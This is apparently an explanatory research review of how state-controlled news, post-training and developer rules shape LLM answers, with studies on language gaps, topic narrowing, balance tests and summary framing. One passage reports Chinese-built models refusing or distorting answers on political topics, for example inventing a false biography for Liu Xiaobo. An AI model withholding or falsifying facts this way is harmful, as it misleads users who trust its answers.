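The examples don't always follow this order. When the researchers asked whether China's local elections were fair, the copy trained on general web pages answered with an unqualified yes, while the one trained on unscripted news answered yes but listed several problems.

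The 80 percent is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't show how much more favourable the answers became. A slight but consistent change could produce the same figure. When GPT-4o rated each answer by itself, scripted news still had the largest effect. Both measures cover tone, which is one part of framing, but not salience.

The unscripted news helps separate the effect of how the government tells a story from the effect of what the story is about. Both news copies learned from Chinese newspapers of the same years, on the same broad topics. The gap between them is therefore not explained by training on Chinese text, which might change the answers of a model that had hardly seen the language, or by training on political text, which might change its political answers. The main difference is that the central government wrote one set of articles and the newspapers wrote the other.

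The two sets still differ in more than wording. The researchers matched articles using categories as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance", so they could have paired a script about a national campaign with a newspaper's own report on a town meeting. Scripted articles may contain different facts, and they use more uniform language, which a model might learn faster regardless of tone. The gap therefore reflects the government's whole editorial line, including its choice of events, not just framing. It probably understates the effect of state control, since the unscripted articles came from newspapers that also work under censorship.

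The experiment also exaggerates some features of real training. The added passages were the last text that Llama saw before its post-training, and models tend to remember recent text better. The researchers advise caution about the experiment for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. A model that already knew a lot of Chinese might have changed less, and translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the added text. The main results did hold for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

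### The same question in Chinese and English

Scripted news changed Llama's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. It had smaller effects in languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and some effect in English. If commercial models were trained on similar news, their answers should also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5. They asked it the same questions in both languages and translated the answers into a single language. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. For 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

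The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. Answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so a model sometimes judged its own answers. However, correcting the scores with human judgements made little difference.

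Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which fits the Chinese government's foreign policy better than it fits national pride. One rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does, but this doesn't explain the answers about Russia and North Korea. Another is that Chinese text is more positive in general. That fits the results poorly, because answers about the United States and Britain were not consistently more favourable in Chinese.

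Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of state-coordinated news from that of everything else written under Chinese censorship, including posts whose authors withhold criticism. In the Llama experiment, general web pages also made the answers more favourable. Post-training could also contribute. If developers did more of it in English, it might have made English answers more critical of authoritarian governments and changed the Chinese ones less.

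Waight and colleagues also checked whether the language gap appears for questions people really ask. They took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

In a separate sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted an answer. When asked for an essay, the model selects which points to include, so comparing how often Chinese and English essays mention topics such as censorship would measure salience, whereas Waight and colleagues measured only favourability.

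### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of news causes the language gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with controlled media. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live, so that each country's media probably supply much of the text in its language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

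The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave a more favourable answer in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language. This is consistent with news outlets competing for readers by publishing bad news, though it could also reflect what foreigners choose to write about those countries in English.

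Several checks make it less likely that a general difference between languages explains the pattern. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about China and the United States. It mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and when they used other measures of media freedom.

But press freedom is correlated with other factors, such as a country's wealth and how much people write online in its language. In a language with few web pages, official sites may supply most of the political text even without strict censorship. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in such languages, particularly if they publish a lot and repeat the same phrases. They found a similar pattern for public health agencies' vaccine schedules, so an institution can have this influence without censoring anything.

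The models in the published paper were out of date when it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated several tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability across 38 countries. The formula used earlier for the stance correlations gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.80 to −0.94, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Every newer model was also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so the age and small size of the earlier models can't explain the language gap.

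Newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases, but changes to the test may explain part of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also accepted a match anywhere in the completion, and a match is more likely in a longer completion. Nobody has repeated the training experiment on a large commercial model, so the direct causal evidence still comes from the two small Llamas.

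### Text from the press or rules from the developer

A model can also favour a government because its developer made it do so. Comparing one model's answers in two languages gives some idea of how the text in each language affected it. Comparing models from different developers in the same language gives some idea of the developers' influence, though developers also choose different training text.

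Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show why researchers need to compare a model's answers with another model's as well as across languages. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's answers about China as more favourable than its own for 99 percent of the questions. A newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is strongly favourable to China in both languages, so its language gap is small. A researcher who looked only at that gap might conclude that state media had hardly affected the model.

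To address this, *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, puts every combination of model and language on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). A competitor wins by giving the answer more favourable to the country in question. Messing reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of nine models for favourability to China in both Chinese and English. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". It could have learned these from Chinese news and reproduced them in English, or its developer could have trained it to use them.

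Refusals are a clearer sign of rules imposed by a developer, since news articles contain few examples of an assistant declining to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese-built models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five American ones between 0 and 2.8 percent. Most models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the language of the training text were the main cause of refusals, the difference between languages should have been larger.

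The Chinese-built models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics that people can discuss fairly openly in China. A general lack of skill or a cautious style would probably have affected those questions too. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four and was the only one based on a version that predated China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't establish a cause.

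Some models answered but left out or replaced the important facts. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, to a question about internet censorship, omitted the system that blocks foreign websites and described the government as managing the internet lawfully to create "a clean space". The made-up biography could be an ordinary error by a model with no training text about Liu, because censors have removed so much text about dissidents. The answer about the internet could come from official articles or from a developer's rule. Completely inaccurate answers were generally more common from the Chinese-built models, at 8 to 22 percent, than from the American ones, at 6 to 10 percent. Either gaps in the training text or a developer's rules could raise Pan and Xu's count of inaccurate answers,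 so the count doesn't establish the cause.

Refusals also complicate the comparison across countries. For the newer models, *Cross-National Audit*, also on the project's website, leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 34 percent of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's score may therefore exclude the most sensitive questions.

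In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of developers. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positively its own description portrayed the person. The researchers also labelled each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, to see which causes a model tended to favour.

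Both the language of the prompt and the developer of the model affected how models described political figures. Prompts in Chinese produced more positive descriptions of people who supported China's government and more negative ones of its critics. Chinese-built models were also particularly negative about those critics. The largest differences between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English fit this pattern. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

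That last comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't show how much each contributes. The wider results have a similar problem. Russian developers' models, for example, supported only Russian and English. The ratings also combine tone with the choice of facts. A description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence files, might seem positive because it praises him or because it leaves out the criminal charges. Someone could test salience by counting which facts each model included in its descriptions.

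The differences between American models are easier to interpret, because all of them answered in English. Google's Gemini was more positive than the others about people associated with equality and environmental protection, while xAI's Grok was more positive about those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. All these companies had access to much the same English-language web, so the differences probably come more from filtering, data mixtures and post-training than from what the press had published. Buyl and colleagues did not investigate which of these was responsible.

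## How post-training changes which topics a model raises

A model may inherit its default emphasis from published text. The main alternative explanation is that the emphasis comes from the people who write the model's example answers, compare its outputs and write the guidelines for both tasks. Their choices could even explain why a model's emphasis resembles a newspaper's, since raters who follow the news may share its editors' sense of what matters.

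Training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, but there is far less of this text, and its format matches the way users ask questions. If nine in ten example answers about the environment begin with renewable energy, the model will tend to begin there too, whatever the proportions in its pretraining corpus. Examples that don't mention the environment can also affect what the model says about it. If a developer asks writers for short, practical answers, the model may answer a question about climate change by discussing solar panels and leave out political reform.

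### From a slight preference to a near-certain mention

Preference training can change mention rates far more than raters intend. A common method raises the average score that a reward model gives to the answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives answer y the probability

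p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's score. Suppose that answers mentioning renewable energy all get one score and the rest all get another. If raters choose the answer with the mention in a share q of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model implies a difference in score of log[q/(1 − q)]. The formula then becomes

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β)

The odds of a mention are its probability divided by the probability of no mention. A base model that mentions renewable energy in 60 percent of its answers has odds of 1.5. If raters choose those answers 60 percent of the time and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86, which is a mention rate of 98.9 percent. Other starting points give these results:

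| Mention rate in the base model | Raters choose the mention 40% of the time | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5% | 60% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 10% | 86.5% |

When raters have no preference between topics, this kind of training leaves mention rates unchanged, so it doesn't amplify a topic merely because it is common. But raters may prefer what is familiar, and most reward models in the study mentioned earlier gave higher scores to more common words. In that case, the topics the base model already mentioned most would be mentioned even more, and the rest less. Actual shifts may be smaller, because real training usually stops short of the ideal trade-off and raters judge whole answers.

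### Climate solutions before and after post-training

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured such shifts in eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. The study tested a small base model from each family, the post-trained version of that model and a larger post-trained model. The prompts asked for climate solutions in 64 wordings, combining four adjectives (such as "best"), four nouns (such as "pathway") and four goals (such as "resolve the climate crisis"). Each prompt asked for a single sentence, and each model answered it 50 times.

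GPT-5-mini then picked out the key terms in the answers. It found 94 percent of the terms that the researchers had marked by hand in a sample of 195 answers. The researchers sorted 12,000 terms into 48 topics by correcting groups that software had proposed. A program then assigned each remaining term to the topic of its nearest neighbours, matching human labels nearly nine times out of ten.

For each topic, Peter and colleagues treated the number of mentions in 50 answers as binomial, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a weighted coin. The probability p of a mention depends on the model and the prompt:

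log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b₁ × (small, post-trained) + b₂ × (large, post-trained) + family + prompt

Each bracket equals 1 for that version of the model and 0 otherwise, so b₁ and b₂ are changes in the log-odds relative to the base model. The last two terms account for model families that raise a topic more often from the start and for wordings that make the topic more likely to come up.

After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often. They less often mentioned nuclear energy, alternative economic systems, and social and political approaches such as collective action and systemic change. For renewable energy in the large models, the shift was 3.8 (e^3.8 ≈ 45).

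Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but their figure of 45 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20 percent of its answers, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives a mention rate of 92 percent, which is less than five times the original rate. A base model that starts at 50 percent would reach 98 percent, which is less than double. The probability could rise 45-fold only if it started at about 2 percent or less. The odds ratio also compares large post-trained models with small base models, so it includes any effect of size.

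The researchers ran a second test on poverty and homelessness, with the eight base models and the eight large post-trained ones. The table shows results from both tests. Its last column applies each ratio to a topic that a base model raises in 10 percent of its answers.

| Test | Topic | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | A 10% mention rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Renewable energy | 3.8 | 45 | 83% |
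| Climate | Nuclear energy | −2.0 | 0.135 | 1.5% |
| Poverty | Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Poverty | Reskilling | 2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Poverty | Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Poverty | Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes, which earlier research had also found in public debate. If so, post-training may have amplified an emphasis that was already in the corpus. The rise of universal basic income is harder to explain this way. Basic income and renewable energy are both well-known proposals, so both results would be consistent with raters favouring familiar answers. Odds ratios can't settle the question, because they don't show how common each topic was to begin with.

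Four inexpensive models from leading developers, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, mostly followed the same pattern on climate, often more strongly. They raised many topics almost always or almost never. But they mentioned carbon pricing more often than the open post-trained models did, and nuclear power much more often. The researchers had no base versions of these four models, so these exceptions could be due to newer training text or to different post-training.

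Step-by-step prompting restored some variety. The researchers asked the four models for 15 ideas, told them to make the ideas bolder and more distinct, and then asked for the one-sentence answer. They analysed only that final sentence, where renewable energy and energy efficiency came up less routinely. Social and economic change still rarely appeared, and clean transport became less common.

ClimateGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about the climate, kept more variety in its topics than the general-purpose assistants. Its pattern of topics was closest to that of the base models, although alternative economic systems were an exception. Peter and colleagues say this supports using many specialised models instead of a few general ones. One specialised model is weak evidence for that, especially as the study didn't include the base model that ClimateGPT's developers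 started from.

### What a base model can't show

Peter and colleagues use a base model as a stand-in for its training text. They argue that this makes their estimate of narrowing conservative, because a base model has already lost some of the variety in that text. That is plausible for overall variety but doesn't carry over to single topics. If base models mention renewable energy less often than comparable documents in the corpus do, post-training that increases those mentions might bring a model closer to its corpus. Researchers could check this for OLMo 3, whose training data is public, by counting the solutions that comparable documents recommend.

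The base models also received different prompts. Post-trained models got a direct instruction, while base models had to continue a text that began "If I had to describe". That opening sounds like a personal essay or a forum comment, and some of the continuations read like one. OLMo 3's base model wrote that solving the economic system would solve the climate problem, and added that this "might sound absurd". As in the earlier example about causes of death, the same model can put a different topic first when the context changes. Giving both prompts to the post-trained models would show how much of the shift comes from the wording.

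Every prompt also contained the word "concrete". A model that follows instructions well should name a specific measure, such as wind power, rather than a general one, such as systemic change, so some of the shift may come from better instruction-following. The post-trained version of OLMo 3 took "concrete" to mean the building material and recommended a reinforced concrete structure. Post-trained answers also tended to be shorter, which leaves less room for secondary topics, and the statistical model does not account for length.

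### Narrowing across models

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use the term "generative monoculture" for model output that is less varied than the human-written training data for the same task. One of their examples is a model that writes only positive reviews of a controversial book. This narrowing can affect the topics a model covers as well as its opinions. Wu et al. identify training on human preferences as a cause.

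Models from different companies also resemble one another. Peter and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that different models gave similar answers to many real-world questions. They also cite Wright and colleagues, who found that 27 models made a narrower range of claims than basic web searches returned. As with the models' estimates of existential risk from AI, this similarity doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

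Less variety is sometimes acceptable. Someone who asks for the best solution probably wants a considered recommendation rather than a random draw from everything people have proposed. A base model that names renewable energy 60 percent of the time and an assistant that names it every time may be capable of naming the same alternatives. The loss of variety becomes serious when many people rely on the same few models and all get the same recommendation.

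### How developers define and test balance

Developers publish standards for how their models should treat competing views. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, listed "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might steer a user (OpenAI, 2025). On disputed topics, OpenAI wanted models to describe the significant views and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Users and developers could change this default, within limits.

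OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. Honesty and human agency are the two most relevant to what a model emphasises. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that always recommended the same solution would arguably do little to strengthen that ability, but the value alone doesn't determine how much space each view should get. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so a major change in OpenAI's approach to balance seems unlikely.

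Models don't always meet these standards. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI reported scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models in tests of compliance with an earlier version of the Spec. Those tests cover every part of the Spec that concerns text, so the scores don't measure emphasis separately.

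OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores emphasis directly. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles, and GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias. One of these, asymmetric coverage, means stressing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side. It was among the three most common kinds, along with opinions the model presented as its own and language that amplified the user's slant.

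Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o, which had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. The evaluation left out web search.

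In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it aims for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It tests this with paired prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue the opposite. A grading model checks whether one side gets full paragraphs and the other only bullet points, whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the tested model refuses.

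Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. These scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that Claude marked as uneven because they differed in depth of argument, evidence or structure, and suggests that GPT-5 gave these differences less weight when grading. Anthropic also uses standing instructions to influence Claude's answers without further training. According to Fortune (2025), these instructions tell the model to use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions.

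The two companies therefore judge balance against different baselines. Equal depth suits a user who asks for each side's case in turn. For a general question, OpenAI's proportional rule would keep a fringe view from taking up half the answer, but applying it requires judging how much support each view has.

Both tests measure how fairly a model treats political views on a subject the prompt supplies, in one answer or a pair of answers, so neither is designed to detect a shift like the one in climate solutions. A sentence recommending wind and solar power can be fair by that standard. The skew appears only when someone counts the topics across many answers.

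### How much of the corpus's emphasis survives

Post-training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI still affected the models' choices after post-training. Finished assistants also still describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Those results concern conduct and tone, but mention rates can change so much during post-training that a finished model's rates are a poor guide to the proportions in its corpus.

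Suppose two base models have learned from different newspapers, and one mentions renewable energy in 40 percent of its answers and the other in 60 percent. If the same post-training multiplies the odds of a mention by 45 in both, the rates become 96.8 and 98.5 percent. The odds still differ by a factor of 2.25, but the gap between the rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than two. The gap also shrinks when post-training makes a topic less common. If the two models mention nuclear power in 10 and 20 percent of their answers, and post-training multiplies the odds by 0.135, the rates fall to 1.5 and 3.3 percent.

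An assistant can therefore keep some of the emphasis of its training text even though its one-sentence answers hardly show it. A researcher could look for that emphasis by asking for ten solutions instead of one and recording their order, since a longer list has room for topics that post-training has pushed out of the first sentence.

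## What models keep and reframe when they summarise

A model's priorities are easier to study in summaries than in open answers. As in the retelling experiments, the model is given all the facts, so ignorance can't explain what it leaves out. Other explanations for the omissions are harder to separate.

Suppose a newspaper article about a factory closure opens with the 400 people who will lose their jobs, and a model's summary opens the same way. The model may have learned from news stories that job losses are the main point and that the main point comes first. It may be copying the emphasis of this article. Or it may make poor use of text that comes late in a long document.

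Changing the source helps separate these causes. If the job losses are moved to the last paragraph and the summary still leads with them, the model isn't just following the article's order. If the summary omits them only when the article is very long, limited attention is the likely cause. And if the company's press release about the same closure produces a summary about "restructuring", the model is copying its source's framing.

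### What survives in ten words

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models prioritise by asking for shorter and shorter summaries. They had 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, summarise documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, on the assumption that a model with little space drops the least important material first. The documents were clinical trial abstracts, sections of astrophysics and computational linguistics papers, and meeting transcripts. The researchers chose unusual tasks, such as summarising an abstract, so that the models would have seen few examples to imitate.

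GPT-4o wrote questions that summaries of each kind of document typically answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score on a question is

score = (claims in the answer that the summary supports) / (all claims in the answer)

If the answer to a question about side effects contains six claims and a summary supports three of them, the question scores 0.5. A question is highly salient by this measure if it still scores well when the summary is only ten words long.

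Even ten-word summaries of clinical trials usually gave the subject of the study and the condition it treated. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared at 100 words or more. Only 26 percent of the 200 abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently kept some of this information. How common a topic was in the abstracts therefore doesn't fully explain what the models kept, though its frequency in the training corpus may differ.

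Each model made much the same choices each time it summarised a document. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between a model's repeated summaries was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with other developers' models. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini. Shared training text could explain this, but so could newer and larger models being better at recognising what matters in a document.

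The comparison with people only weakly supports that second explanation. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was in their own field, and their ratings correlated with the models' summaries at 0.24 on average. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with their ratings correlating at an average of 0.60 on meetings and only 0.16 on astrophysics. For meetings, four models' summaries matched the experts fairly well, at 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.16 for a program that selected text at random. For clinical trials, random selection scored 0.31, within the range of 0.24 to 0.34 for the six models that Trienes and colleagues list.

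Some of their examples from clinical trials show where models and physicians differ. All the scores run from 1 to 5:

| Question | Physicians' rating | Model's own rating | Salience in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| What was the main treatment? | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| How did the groups compare? | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Which results were statistically significant? | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
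| What does the study imply or recommend? | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

One physician thought readers should work out a study's implications for themselves, but the summaries gave these implications as much prominence as the main outcome. Abstracts usually put implications at the end, so a preference for openings can't explain this. Limited attention is also an unlikely explanation, because the abstracts averaged only 290 words. The models may have copied the emphasis of the abstracts, which often give conclusions a separate heading. They may also have learned it from medical news reports, which tend to stress what a finding means and leave out the statistics.

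A model's ratings of what is important are a poor guide to what it keeps in a summary. The correlation between models' ratings and their own summaries ranged from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. For clinical trials, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the physicians' ratings at 0.56, but its summaries correlated with them at only 0.24. So GPT-4o could estimate what physicians value, but didn't apply this when the prompt simply asked for a summary. Trienes and colleagues advise users to state their priorities in the prompt or train the model on them.

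The physicians rated questions and did not write summaries. If they had to summarise in only ten words, they might also leave out the statistics.

### The pull of the opening

Reporters put the main point of a news story in the opening, so a summary that draws mainly on the opening may be a good one. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) therefore used human summaries as a baseline for where models find their material. They divided each source into ten parts and matched every summary sentence to the source sentence it most resembled. On two collections of news articles, both people and models drew mostly on the opening. On Reddit posts, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used all parts about equally, as people did, so these two models had evidently not learned to favour the opening of every text.

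The models did favour the opening in XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence human summaries that draw on all parts of the text. Each summary is the article's own introductory sentence, separated from the rest of the text. Chhabra and colleagues think the models may pick one early sentence when they have to compress an article so heavily. Length could also explain the contrast with Reddit, because the longest XSum article had 286 sentences, compared with 23 for the longest Reddit post.

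Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, estimated how often summaries give too much weight to the opening of the source. They gave GPT-3.5 and three small open models 1,000 broadcast interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews to summarise. They split each source into thirds and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. On average, 5.94 percent of summaries were biased by this measure.

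That cut-off is arbitrary. An interview's introduction also often names the subject, so a good summary should resemble it. The average differences were small. GPT-3.5's summaries of interviews had a similarity of 0.840 to the first third and 0.823 to the middle. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of Amazon reviews, the share of biased summaries from one Llama model rose from 7.0 to 11.5 percent. Sentence order therefore matters, but shuffling also makes a review harder to follow, so the result doesn't show why the share rose.

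Changing the order of whole articles is a cleaner test, because each one stays readable. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each set in all six possible orders and asked for a neutral overview that represented every side fairly. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Since every article appeared in every position, neither its content nor its slant can explain the difference.

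Position accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in similarity of meaning, and Ma found no significant effect on shared wording or factual consistency. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that it made little difference whether the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first. Scores for shared wording usually changed by less than 0.02. The results are compatible, because only Ma's measure of meaning showed an effect.

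Limits of attention probably explain less in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and tested that document in five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, the variation for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

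*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on prompts with conflicting evidence. Earlier evidence consistently contributed more to the answers, in both large and small models. A current model may therefore be able to find a fact anywhere in a document but still favour what comes first when the evidence conflicts. That would fit a habit learned from news, where important information usually comes first. But the way models process text could also favour early material, and none of these experiments shows that the preference comes from training data.

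### More framing than the BBC, less slant than the source

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared the framing of model-written and human summaries. They collected 15,499 summaries of XSum articles from 27 systems, ranging from early models such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude, and classified each one as framed or not framed. In one case, the BBC's summary sentence reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary, classified as framed, described "a growing scandal" over meat products.

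Three OpenAI models labelled each summary, and the majority decided. An expert, who consulted a second one in doubtful cases, then labelled 320 of the model-written summaries. The expert labels agreed with 77.8 percent of the models' "framed" labels, but also counted as framed 16.3 percent of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". If the models label a share p of summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

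rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

For p = 0.60, the corrected rate is 53 percent, about the same as the rate for the BBC's own summaries of political news. The BBC's rate for health and science was 31 percent. GPT-4, Claude and other large models often exceeded the human rate, and nearly all of them did so on politics.

The correction assumes that the labelling models make the same errors on every system's summaries and on the BBC's, but the experts checked only summaries by models. In earlier tests by Pastorino and others, GPT-4 tended to mistake emotional wording for framing, and such errors would be more common for a system with a livelier style. Framed texts also tended to be longer, though the relationship was weak. The labels don't show whether the framing came from the article, so a framed summary may faithfully reflect a framed report.

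The best evidence that framing is a learned habit comes from further training. Models trained on XSum's own summaries produced 8 to 19 points less framing (95 percent confidence interval) than the same models without this training. The source articles were of the same kind, so the training probably changed how the models wrote. The BBC's introductory sentences, which XSum uses as summaries, may have taught them a plainer style. If so, the models picked up an editorial practice from their training text. But most of these models are now old, and poor summaries can score low on framing because they express no clear interpretation.

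Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with its source and found that framing changed in 21.86 percent of cases. But they measured only sentiment, using GPT-4o-mini to label texts as positive, neutral or negative. Among summaries of interviews, 8.9 to 13.1 percent went from negative to neutral and 7.3 to 8.6 percent from neutral to negative. Changes in both directions could come from lost detail or labelling errors as easily as from a consistent tendency in the models. In one example, a mixed review of a tablet counted as neutral, although the reviewer was disappointed and was returning it, and the summary counted as negative.

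Changes that go mostly in one direction are better evidence of a habit. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets and the summaries that three web browsers produced for each. The summaries were less angry than the originals for 56.1 percent of the articles that expressed anger, and introduced anger for only 2.3 percent of the others. They reduced the slant of 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones, and were neutral for 94.7 percent of neutral articles. Most partisan articles therefore kept their slant when summarised, as expected if the browsers copied from the source, but when the slant changed, it usually moved towards neutral.

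Labelling errors could account for some of this softening. If a neutral article is mislabelled as partisan, its summary is likely to be correctly labelled neutral. Such errors don't easily explain the differences between browsers, which all summarised the same articles. Microsoft's Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, compared with 19 and 21 percent for Perplexity's Comet. The products must differ in some way, whether in the model, its post-training or its instructions.

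All three browsers toned down articles that favoured Republicans more often than articles that criticised them, at average rates of 41.2 and 22.6 percent. Xia and colleagues suggest that writers may express praise and criticism differently. For example, if criticism consists mainly of reported events and praise mainly of adjectives, a short summary will tend to keep the criticism and drop the praise.

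These findings are compatible with the high framing rates in *Frame In, Frame Out*. A summary can be less partisan than its source and still call an event a scandal. The two studies also used different baselines. Pastorino and Moosavi compared models with BBC writers, while Xia and colleagues compared summaries with the original articles.

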